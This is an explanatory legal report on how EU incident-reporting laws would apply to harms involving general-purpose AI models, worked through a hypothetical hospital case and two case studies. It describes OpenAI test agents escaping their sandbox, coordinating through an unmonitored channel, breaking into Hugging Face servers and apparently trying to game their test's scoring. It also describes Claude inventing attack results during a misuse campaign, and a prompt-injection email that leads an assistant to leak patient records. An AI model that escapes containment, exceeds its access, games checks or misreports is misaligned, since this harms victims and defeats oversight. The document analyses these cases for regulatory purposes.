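# AI-related incidents reported under NIS2, DORA, the DSA and the Cyber Resilience Act

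## How EU incident-reporting laws apply to harm involving a general-purpose AI model

Several European Union laws require incident reporting, which means telling a public authority about a serious failure, attack or injury soon after it happens. Hospitals and energy companies report cyberattacks under NIS2, the EU's directive on the cybersecurity of important organisations. Banks and insurers report technology failures under DORA, the regulation on digital resilience in finance. The Cyber Resilience Act covers security flaws in connected products, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) sets the rules for online platforms. None of these four laws is about AI, but the AI Act, in force since August 2024, added two reporting duties, one for companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose AI models and one for companies that supply AI systems for sensitive uses.

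A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. When such a model contributes to harm, several of these laws may apply at once, and different companies may have to report to different authorities. Each company's reporting duties depend first on its place in the supply chain.

### The supply chain

Suppose a company develops a large language model and sells access to it through an API, an online connection that lets customers' software send requests to the model and receive its answers. A second company uses the API to build an office assistant that summarises documents, drafts letters and searches mailboxes. A hospital buys the assistant for its administrative staff. The first company is the model provider, the second is a downstream provider, and the hospital is a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in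 its own work. The definitions are in Article 3 of the AI Act. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces the Act with all the 2026 changes marked.

The assistant might omit a drug allergy from its summary of a referral letter, and a patient could end up in intensive care as a result. Or an attacker might send the hospital an email containing hidden instructions, and the assistant might follow them and forward patient records to an outside address. In both cases the hospital sees the harm first. The downstream provider probably has logs of what the assistant did. The model provider has, at most, a stream of requests from a business customer, which may not show that a patient fell ill or that records were sent outside the hospital.

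### Systemic-risk models and the AI Office

Among providers of general-purpose AI models, only those whose models carry "systemic risk" must report incidents under the AI Act. The Act ties this risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models and to effects that can spread at scale, whether through a model's reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

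A model gets this classification if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training uses more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers). A company whose model meets the capability test must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the classification stands if the Commission rejects the argument. The Commission must also publish a list of these models, so a hospital or software company should be able to check whether the model it relies on is listed.

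The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises model providers. Where the AI Act mentions the AI Office, it legally means the Commission. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026 to make the AI Office the sole supervisor of two groups. The first is AI systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. The second is AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions include AI in products under EU product-safety law, such as medical devices, and certain systems that financial institutions provide.

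In the hospital example, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the assistant, because the companies that made them are unrelated. If the model provider had sold its own assistant to the hospital, the AI Office would normally supervise both.

### What counts as a serious incident

The AI Act's term for a reportable event is "serious incident". Article 3(49) defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four harms:

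- a death, or serious damage to someone's health;
- serious disruption to how critical infrastructure is managed or run, if it cannot be reversed;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The missing allergy warning fits the first harm because an indirect link suffices. It is less clear whether the stolen patient records fit the third. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, but the definition requires an infringement of a legal obligation, and an organisation can have records stolen even if it has met all of its obligations. The second harm is also hard to establish. If an attack shut down the hospital's systems for three days and staff then restored everything, a lawyer could argue that the disruption was serious but not irreversible.

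A bigger difficulty is that the definition covers AI systems and does not mention models. Under the Act, a model is a component that becomes part of a system when someone adds an interface or builds it into software. Yet the reporting duty for model providers uses the same term, "serious incident", and the Act does not define it separately for models. On a strict reading, a model provider must report only when a system containing its model has malfunctioned or had an incident, and one of the four harms has followed. That would exclude events that matter a good deal to a regulator of models, such as the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from the company's servers before anyone has used them to do harm.

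### The model provider's duty and Commitment 9

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Providers must report to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The only deadline is "without undue delay". *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, quotes the provision in full.

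The detail comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that model providers can use to show that they meet their duties under the Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments, the ninth of which covers serious incidents. A company that does not sign the Code still has the legal duty but must show compliance another way.

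Under Commitment 9 the time limit for the first report depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to physical or mental health, to property or to the environment, and for infringements of fundamental-rights law.

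The company must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to the harm. These limits apply "save in exceptional circumstances", which the measure does not define.

The five-day category has no counterpart among the four harms of Article 3(49). It partly closes the gap over stolen weights and also covers cyberattacks that used a model as a tool. But under the Code's glossary, the AI Act's definitions prevail wherever the two conflict, so a company could argue that a breach which has caused none of the four harms is not a serious incident at all. The argument looks weak for a company that has signed the Code, because the Code expressly lists such breaches and signatories are meant to read its commitments in light of their purpose. A company that has not signed could make the argument more credibly.

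All four reporting periods begin when the model provider becomes aware that its model was involved. If the hospital never tells the maker of the assistant, or the maker never tells the model provider, the fifteen-day period for reporting the patient's injury does not begin. The Code (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also make reporting easier for downstream providers, users and others by telling them about any direct channels to the company or the authorities. The Code cannot oblige the hospital to use these channels, because it binds only the model providers that sign it.

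The first report covers seven items, each to the best of the company's knowledge:

1. when the incident started and ended;
2. the harm and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events;
4. which model was involved;
5. what material exists that shows the model's involvement;
6. what the company has done or plans to do;
7. what it recommends the authorities do.

The company can later add a root cause analysis, which includes the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. It can also add any pattern in its monitoring connected to the incident, such as data on near misses (situations that could have become serious incidents but did not). A near miss does not by itself start a deadline. If the company lacks information, it records the gap in the report, and it may have to redact details to comply with other EU law.

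While an incident remains unresolved, the company must update its report at least every four weeks. The final report, with all nine items, is due within 60 days of resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The deadline for the final report therefore depends partly on how quickly the company acts. The company can cover several similar incidents in one report if it keeps to the timetable of the first. It must keep its records for at least five years.

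Signatories to the Code also "recognise that the reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing". This clause is in the recitals, the explanatory part at the front, and does not promise immunity. A report could still lead the AI Office to open an inquiry, and the clause does not determine how a court would treat the same facts in a claim for damages. act legal compares the clause with data-breach notification under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, where a notification does not automatically lead to a sanction. It leaves open whether the principle will hold in practice.

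The Commission issued a form for these reports on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes the form's fields as following the Code's list of information. Lawyers at act legal noted that the form lacks a clear field for marking a report as first, intermediate or final, which they would have expected.

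### The four other laws

The other laws cover the same events but require reports from the organisation that suffered the disruption or sold the faulty product. The table draws on Article 23 of NIS2, Article 19 of DORA and its 2025 rules on deadlines, Article 18 of the DSA and Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act.

| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Who receives it first | Deadlines |
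|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Important organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, health, transport and digital infrastructure | A significant incident: severe disruption or financial loss for the organisation, or considerable damage to others, actual or possible | The national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or another national authority | Early warning within 24 hours; fuller notification within 72 hours; final report one month after that |
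| DORA | Banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial entities | A major ICT-related incident | The firm's financial supervisor | First notice within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major and normally within 24 hours of learning of it; intermediate report within 72 hours of the first notice; final report one month later |
| DSA | Hosting services, including online platforms | No general duty to report incidents; only a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety | Police or judicial authorities | Promptly |
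| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | An actively exploited vulnerability, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | A national CSIRT and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time through one portal | Early warning within 24 hours; fuller notification within 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix is available (vulnerability) or one month after the fuller notification (incident) |

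Unlike the other three laws, the DSA has no general duty to report incidents. Very large online platforms must assess the risks of their services at least once a year, and again before they launch features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The Commission receives these assessments, but a platform can have a surge in illegal AI-generated images without having to file an incident report under the DSA.

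The reporting triggers in the other three laws do not depend on whether AI was involved. A hospital reports a theft of patient records under NIS2 whether the thief exploited an AI assistant or found a written-down password. None of the four laws places a duty on a company simply because it provides an AI model, although the company may fall under one of them in another role, such as cloud service provider or app manufacturer.

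These laws also set shorter deadlines than the Code does. In the stolen-records example, the hospital must send its CSIRT an early warning within a day, while the model provider has five days from when it discovers its involvement. So the first official record of an attack through an AI model will usually be a cybersecurity report from a victim, who may not know that a model was involved or which one it was.

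### Which duties apply in December 2026

The reporting rules in all four laws now apply. The DSA has applied in full since February 2024 and DORA since January 2025. EU countries had to apply NIS2 from October 2024, each through its own national law. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules began to apply on 11 September 2026, more than a year before most of its other requirements, and they cover products already on sale.

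Model providers have had a duty to report to the AI Office since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for the first year. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), requests for information, access to models and recalls would be possible only from 2 August 2026. The Commission now has these powers and can also fine a model provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). If an office assistant still runs on such a model, there may not yet be anyone further up its supply chain with a duty to report.

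Article 73, the AI Act's other reporting duty, applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. These are systems for uses such as recruitment, policing or emergency triage, or safety components in regulated products. Providers must report serious incidents to the authority of the country where the incident occurred, within two days for critical infrastructure and widespread infringements, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious incidents. The time runs from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident. High-risk providers supervised solely by the AI Office report to it instead, and it passes the information to a national authority. Some providers that already report under equivalent EU laws have to report only fundamental-rights infringements under Article 73.

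The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. But the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so, read alone, it has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026.

In practice, Article 73 of the AI Act has almost nothing to apply to until the rules that determine which systems are high-risk take effect. Those rules are in Section 1 of Chapter III, and without them the Act has no working category of high-risk systems whose providers could have to report incidents. Under the amended transitional rule in Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. A recruitment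 tool that went on sale in 2026 and never changes much could therefore stay outside Article 73 indefinitely. The text strongly supports this reading, though no court or regulator appears to have confirmed it.

Guidance from the Commission might settle the point, but the Act required it by August 2025, and the final version had still not appeared when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed progress in summer 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), published in September, describes incident reports as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. It covers high-risk systems and does not address the model provider's duty. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a public consultation on the draft and asked for examples of how Article 73 interacts with other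 reporting regimes.

The hospital's two incidents now lead to very different reporting duties. The hospital must report the theft of patient records to its CSIRT under NIS2 if the incident is significant, and normally to the data protection authority as well. The maker of the assistant may also owe a report under the Cyber Resilience Act, if its software counts as a product under that law. Nobody owes a report under Article 73 for the missing allergy warning, and an ordinary office assistant would probably not count as high-risk even in 2028. NIS2 also fits poorly, because no attack or outage occurred. Of the duties described here, only the model provider's clearly covers the injury to the patient, but the model provider is the company least likely to hear about it.

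## NIS2 and the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents when they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Both companies later published accounts detailed enough to work out what a NIS2 report on the intrusion would have contained, when it would have been due and who would have received it.

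### The intrusion

An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps, without a person directing each one. OpenAI was running its agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI (2026) said in a statement on 21 July that it had turned off some of its usual safety filters to measure what the models could do. It ran them in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept them off the internet. The agents found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and went looking for it.

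Two models took part. According to OpenAI's August technical report, most of the activity came from a research model that only a few OpenAI staff used and that the company never intended to release. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale in July, though the agents ran it with reduced safeguards. Researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reviewing the agents' records. METR's report on the review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a channel OpenAI did not know they would use, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

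The incident is usually dated from 9 July. Hugging Face traced the first action to 02:28 UTC that day, but the agents were then still working from computers outside the company. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, they entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July. OpenAI's technical report gives the same dates for the break-in itself.

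*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from Hugging Face's technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions. Most of them failed. According to OpenAI, the successful ones took the agents from a single server process to administrator-level control of several server clusters in under 13 hours. The agents collected passwords and access keys, read some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

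The effect on customers was much smaller. According to the timeline that Schneier quotes, the agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test, and read technical records of search queries. One agent copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one. Hugging Face found no other effect on the models, datasets and applications that its customers use.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack carried out from start to finish by an autonomous agent system. The company could not identify the model behind it, but thought it might be a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

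### How OpenAI found out

A legal analysis on Mondaq notes that OpenAI became aware of the problem only after Hugging Face's disclosure. That is right about the order of events, but it does not follow that OpenAI learned of its role from the disclosure. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it did so as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts this contact on 16 July.)

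The first sign came on 19 July, when OpenAI's own monitoring alerted staff to unusual activity in its research systems. They traced it to an ExploitGym run but saw no link to Hugging Face at first. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's platform, and they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and that the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its own investigation.

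In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI credits its security team with discovering the activity "internally". This fairly describes the alert, but linking the two incidents depended on information from Hugging Face. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's own inquiry, so it cannot settle how OpenAI found out. According to Reuters' reporting, as relayed by Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, staff began to notice signs of an escape over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, which is consistent with OpenAI's account.

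OpenAI had also received earlier warnings. Its monitoring flagged agent activity in the research systems on 27 June, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

### Whether NIS2 covered Hugging Face

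NIS2 applies to organisations of the types listed in its two annexes, normally once they have at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in turnover and assets. Hugging Face almost certainly exceeds this size, and the best match among the listed types is "cloud computing service provider". The directive defines a cloud service as one that gives customers on-demand remote access to a scalable pool of shared computing resources. Hugging Face stores users' models and datasets and runs their applications on Spaces, which Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) describes as a cloud-hosted platform.

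NIS2 also lists social networking platforms, and Hugging Face (2023) mentioned its own "social features and communication platforms" in comments on the DSA. A regulator could therefore put the company in either category or both. The choice would make little difference to reporting because the rules for the two categories are similar.

It is harder to determine which country's law applies. Most organisations under NIS2 fall under the jurisdiction of each EU country where they are established, but Article 26 places a cloud provider under only the country of its "main establishment" in the EU. This is the country where the provider mainly takes its decisions on cybersecurity risk. If it takes them outside the EU, its main establishment is in the EU country where it carries out its cybersecurity operations or, if that country cannot be determined, the one where it has the most employees.

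In its DSA comments, Hugging Face described itself as based in both the United States and France, though news reports usually describe it as American. Mondaq places it in the United States, and NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* calls it a New York-based startup. Its French company, Hugging Face S.A.S., has an address in Paris, and under the directive's recitals a subsidiary can count as an establishment. France is therefore the most likely member state to have jurisdiction, although the public record does not show where Hugging Face takes its security decisions.

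If the French company did not count as an EU establishment, Hugging Face would be a non-EU provider offering services in the EU. It would have to name a representative in one of the EU countries where it offers services, and that country's law would apply. If it named nobody, any EU country where it offers services could take legal action against it.

France had no law implementing NIS2 in July 2026, although the deadline had passed in October 2024. On 8 July, the day before the first recorded action in the intrusion, the European Commission took France to the EU Court of Justice over the delay, according to ChannelNews' *La transposition de NIS 2 entre dans sa phase finale* (2026). The National Assembly approved a bill on 17 November by 464 votes to 64. A joint committee of seven deputies and seven senators then still had to agree on a common text, according to ChannelNews' *L’Assemblée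 nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026).

Even then, the duty to report will not start immediately. On the day of the vote, Clubic's *Projet de loi NIS 2* noted that the government had not yet settled the list of organisations the law will cover. Vincent Strubel, head of the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, expects full compliance only by the end of 2028. Incident reporting could begin sooner, within months of the rules becoming final, according to Alliancy's *Numérique pourri, cyber impossible* (2026).

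This delay matters because a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company, as the EU Court of Justice has held since the 1980s. If France had jurisdiction, Hugging Face therefore had no NIS2 duty to report the intrusion to anyone. Having users in other EU countries, such as Germany or Belgium, would not change this, because Article 26 does not entitle those countries to a report from a cloud provider established in France.

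Hugging Face may also have had a duty under an older French law to inform ANSSI of serious incidents. Silicon's *Sécurité des réseaux* (2018) reported that this law, passed in 2018 to implement the first NIS directive, covered cloud providers. The EU repealed that directive in October 2024, but the repeal did not automatically cancel the French law. Under the GDPR, if the search records contained personal data, Hugging Face had 72 hours to notify a data protection authority unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk.

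OpenAI is an even less likely source of NIS2 reports. NIS2 concerns incidents that affect the services a company provides. OpenAI's agents damaged its own research systems, but the company found no effect on customer data or on how its products worked.

### When an incident is significant

If a national law implementing NIS2 had applied to Hugging Face in July 2026, Article 23 would have required a report only if the incident was significant. The directive's general test for significance is based on disruption, loss or damage. For cloud providers and several other digital services, Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 sets specific thresholds for that test, and an incident that meets any one of them is significant.

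| Threshold for a cloud provider | The Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|
| Direct financial loss, actual or possible, above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower | Unknown; the costs of forensic work and repairs count |
| Actual or possible theft of the provider's trade secrets | Probably met, as agents downloaded four private code repositories |
| Death or considerable damage to a person's health, actual or possible | Not met |
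| Unauthorised and suspected malicious access that could severely disrupt operations | Probably met, as agents gained administrator-level control of server clusters |
| Service completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes | No known outage |
| Service limited for more than an hour for over 5% of EU users or over 1 million, whichever is smaller | No known outage |
| Suspected malicious action that compromises data connected with the service | Met, as agents read private customer datasets |
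| Compromise of such data that affects over 5% of EU users or over 1 million, whichever is smaller | Not met on the known facts |

The regulation also counts smaller incidents together if they share an apparent root cause, happen at least twice within six months, and cause a combined financial loss above the first threshold.

The threshold for suspected malicious action has no minimum number of users, so a handful of private datasets is enough, but it does require suspicion of malice. When Hugging Face detected the intrusion, it had good reason to suspect a criminal, and it reported the matter to law enforcement. After OpenAI came forward, however, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

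In July this change of view came too late to matter, because the deadlines for the early warning and the fuller notification had already passed. In a future case, the victim might know from the first hour that the intruder was an agent from another company's runaway test. It could then argue that nobody acted maliciously. If that argument were accepted, the main remaining grounds for reporting would be the thresholds for financial loss, stolen trade secrets and large numbers of affected users. An intrusion that reached only a few customers' data and no company secrets might not have to be reported. The drafters probably did not anticipate this situation, and a regulator could answer that an agent which uses stolen passwords is acting maliciously whatever its developer intended.

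The rest of the test and the deadlines are the same for human and AI attackers, as Mondaq's analysis confirms. They would also be the same for a criminal who used a commercial model.

### The three reports

The deadlines run from when a company becomes "aware" of a significant incident. Under the recitals of the Implementing Regulation, a company is aware once it is reasonably certain, after an initial assessment, that such an incident has occurred. Hugging Face has not given the hour at which it became aware. In its statement of Thursday 16 July, it said it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", and it cut off the agents on Monday 13 July. If it became aware on that Monday, the early warning was due on 14 July, the incident notification on 16 July and the final report a month after the notification, on 16 August.

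The early warning is very short and must indicate, where applicable, whether the company suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. Hugging Face could have answered yes to both questions on 14 July, given the stolen credentials and its international user base. It would have had no reason to mention AI, although it may already have known that an agent system was responsible.

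The incident notification updates the early warning and adds a first assessment of severity and impact. It also includes any available indicators of compromise, technical traces such as server names and file signatures that help others recognise the same attacker. This notification would have been due on the day of Hugging Face's public statement, so the statement is a good guide to its likely contents. Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. It said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and was still checking whether customer data was affected. It had more than 17,000 recorded events and did not know which model had produced them.

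The indicators of compromise may have been the most useful part for tracing the model. By 20 July Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its records. If it already had the name on 16 July and included it in the indicators, a CSIRT could have called OpenAI three days before OpenAI's own alert. Neither company has said when Hugging Face found the name or understood what it meant, so this is only a possibility.

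Between the notification and the final report, the company has to provide an update only if the CSIRT or another authority asks for one. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July would have been an obvious reason to ask. Without a request, Hugging Face could have waited until 16 August to tell the authorities which models were involved, although that information was public by then.

The final report must contain:

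- a detailed description of the incident, including its severity and impact;
- the type of threat or root cause that probably triggered it;
- the measures that the company has taken and is still taking;
- any effects in other countries.

By mid-August Hugging Face could have provided all of this information. It had published its technical timeline on 27 July, which included the five datasets, the search records and the count of about 17,600 actions. It had closed the flaws that let the agents in, rebuilt the affected servers and begun to replace its credentials. It knew from OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model were responsible, and that the agents had been taking a test.

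The root cause would have been less certain. Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to the test. On 26 August, ten days after the final report would have been due, METR concluded that they had mainly been trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. A regulator of AI models would want to know this, because it bears on how OpenAI designs its tests and what its models do when they are stuck. Article 23 allows a later final report if an incident is ongoing, but has no step for correcting the reported cause of one that is over.

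Under Article 23, the items a company must report do not include which AI model was involved, or whether AI was involved at all. The closest item is the "type of threat or root cause", which a company could accurately give as "unauthorised access through a software flaw". The directive lets the Commission prescribe the information and format of notifications, and national authorities can add questions to their forms, so a form could include a field for the model's name, though the directive does not require one.

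Even if NIS2 notifications had a field for the model's name, it would have been blank on 16 July, and a victim can say little about how a developer ran its test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an article on American reporting laws, lists what outsiders still needed to know about this case: how secure the sandbox was, what instructions the models received, whether similar incidents had happened before and how long OpenAI took to detect the breach. Only OpenAI could answer these questions, and NIS2 would not have required anyone to do so.

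### Where a report would have gone

Under the French bill, Hugging Face would send its reports to ANSSI through a single online portal, which also serves the data protection authority and the two financial supervisors. In countries where companies notify an authority other than the CSIRT, that authority must forward the notification to the CSIRT. The CSIRT should reply within 24 hours of the early warning where possible, with initial feedback and, if the company asks, advice on limiting the damage. If the CSIRT suspects a crime, it also explains how to report the incident to the police.

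Information can then leave the country by two main routes. The faster one is for individual incidents. Where appropriate, and especially if an incident concerns two or more EU countries, national authorities must inform the other affected countries and ENISA without undue delay. They pass on the same type of information that the company supplied, while protecting its security and commercial interests. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably have qualified if any affected customers were in another EU country, but whether any were is not public. If it did qualify, ENISA and the other country could have received the name of the model, as long as Hugging Face had included it in its report and ANSSI had not removed it.

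The slower route covers all notified incidents but includes much less detail. Every three months, each country sends ENISA a summary with anonymised and aggregated data. Every six months, ENISA reports its findings to the Cooperation Group, where national governments coordinate cybersecurity policy, and to the network of national CSIRTs. In these reports, the intrusion would be one case in a total, perhaps under "malicious actions", with no company or model named.

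Neither route includes the AI Office. The Commission has a seat in the Cooperation Group and observes the CSIRT network, so some of its cybersecurity officials might hear of a prominent case and tell their colleagues. But Article 23 does not require anyone to tell the AI Office or the company that made the model. After both companies had made the intrusion public, the AI Office asked OpenAI for information about it, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

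No NIS2 notification about the intrusion is publicly known. Hugging Face's statement mentions law enforcement agencies but no cybersecurity authority. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible, and the FBI declined to comment to Fortune. Authorities do not normally publish the notifications they receive, so Hugging Face may have informed ANSSI or another European agency, voluntarily or because it was required to, without either disclosing it.

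## NIS2 when attackers use a commercial AI model

In November 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed an espionage campaign in which the attackers used Claude Code, a commercial tool that lets Claude write and run software, to do most of the work. People chose the targets in this campaign, whereas nobody had ordered the attack on Hugging Face. A European victim covered by NIS2 would have had to report a significant intrusion, but Anthropic probably had no such duty, even though it could see the whole campaign.

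### What Anthropic found and whom it told

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company discovered the campaign in mid-September 2025. The attackers went unnoticed long enough to launch it, but their sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. The company attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

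The attackers targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. It did not name any victims or countries, so outsiders cannot tell whether NIS2 applied to any of them.

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each operation, for example to decide what to steal. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work or "secrets" that were already public.

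Anthropic notified "relevant authorities", industry partners and, where it thought appropriate, the affected organisations. Its full report does not name the authorities, give the number of organisations it warned or mention whether the warnings named Claude. The report also contains no indicators of compromise, so a company that read it in November could not have used it to search its logs for the same attackers. Anthropic may have shared such details privately.

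### What the victim and the model provider can each see

A victim has the records of its own network. The model provider has its customers' accounts, the prompts they sent and the model's answers.

| Question | Victim | Model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems did the intruder reach? | Often clear from logs of logins, connections and file access | Only what the prompts and answers contain, some of it false |
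| Did an AI model take part? | At best a guess | Yes, if it was the provider's own model |
| Which account gave the orders? | Unknown | Known, though the customer may have signed up under a false name |
| Who else was a target? | Unknown | Visible across the linked accounts |
| What happened after the attackers stopped using the model? | Visible, if the victim is still watching | Unknown |

At the peak of the attack, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human team could match. That speed might make a victim suspicious, but it would not be enough to identify a model, because ordinary scanning software is also fast.

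The provider's information is also incomplete. Anthropic could see only how the attackers used Claude, and it found evidence that they had handed their access to other teams after the first intrusions. Because Claude invented some of its successes, its account of a theft did not prove that one had taken place. The victim's logs could have shown whether it had. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no provider would have had accounts or prompts to examine.

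### How a complete report can leave out the model

If a Belgian chemical manufacturer large enough to fall under NIS2 had discovered one of the successful intrusions in its systems on 15 September 2025, its final report would have been due by 18 October. Anthropic publicly disclosed the intrusions on 13 November, 26 days after that deadline.

Article 23 does not require reports to mention AI. Even if Anthropic had warned the company in September that the intruders used Claude, the company could have left this out and still filed complete and accurate reports on time.

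Most of the other targets would have had nothing to report. NIS2 (*Directive (EU) 2022/2555*, 2022) defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services. If a company stops an attack before it compromises anything, the event is a "near miss", which the company does not have to report. A national authority could therefore have received one report or none about a campaign against 30 organisations.

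### Whether NIS2 covers a model provider

A company such as Anthropic or OpenAI would fall under NIS2 only through one of its services, most plausibly as a cloud provider. According to the directive's recitals, the resources a cloud service offers can include software and applications, and customers should be able to obtain computing capacity without dealing with the provider's staff.

An AI model's API fits NIS2's definition of cloud computing fairly well. A business opens an account, sends ten requests or ten million, and shares the provider's hardware with other customers. In *The EU Data Act and Generative AI*, Gauci makes a similar argument about the Data Act, an EU law that, among other things, helps customers switch between cloud providers. The Act's definition of a "data processing service" closely resembles NIS2's definition of cloud computing. In Gauci's view, a business that pays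 for a model through a metered API is in substance buying computing power.

Consumer chatbots are probably different. The Commission's guidance on the Data Act excludes music streaming because the customer pays for music, not computing resources. Gauci reasons that a chatbot user likewise pays for answers. A model provider could try to extend this reasoning to its API, since a business customer also sends text and gets text back. That argument seems weaker under NIS2, whose recitals expressly include ready-made software.

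The provider could also cite the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, which the law firm Weil summarises in *Are you a GPAI model provider*. The guidelines list an API and a cloud computing service as separate ways to place a model on the market. But these are only examples, which can overlap, and the list doesn't define cloud computing.

*OpenAI's cybersecurity is probably regulated by NIS*, an article about the United Kingdom's separate rules, concluded that Anthropic's API might count as a cloud service. Those rules also cover search engines, but the article ruled out treating Claude as one because Claude could not browse the web at the time. It now can, so the question is open again, including under NIS2, which also covers search engines.

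A large AI provider is therefore probably covered by NIS2 because of its business API, although no regulator appears to have confirmed this. ENISA keeps a register of cloud providers and similar companies, but the directive gives access only to national authorities, so outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic or OpenAI is on it.

### Whether misuse of a working service is an incident

Even as a cloud provider, Anthropic probably had no incident to report. Article 23 concerns incidents with a significant impact on the provision of the company's own services. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Claude went down or that other customers' data leaked. The attackers used a working service to break into the victims' systems. Similarly, an email company does not have to file a NIS2 report when a customer uses a working mailbox to send fraudulent messages.

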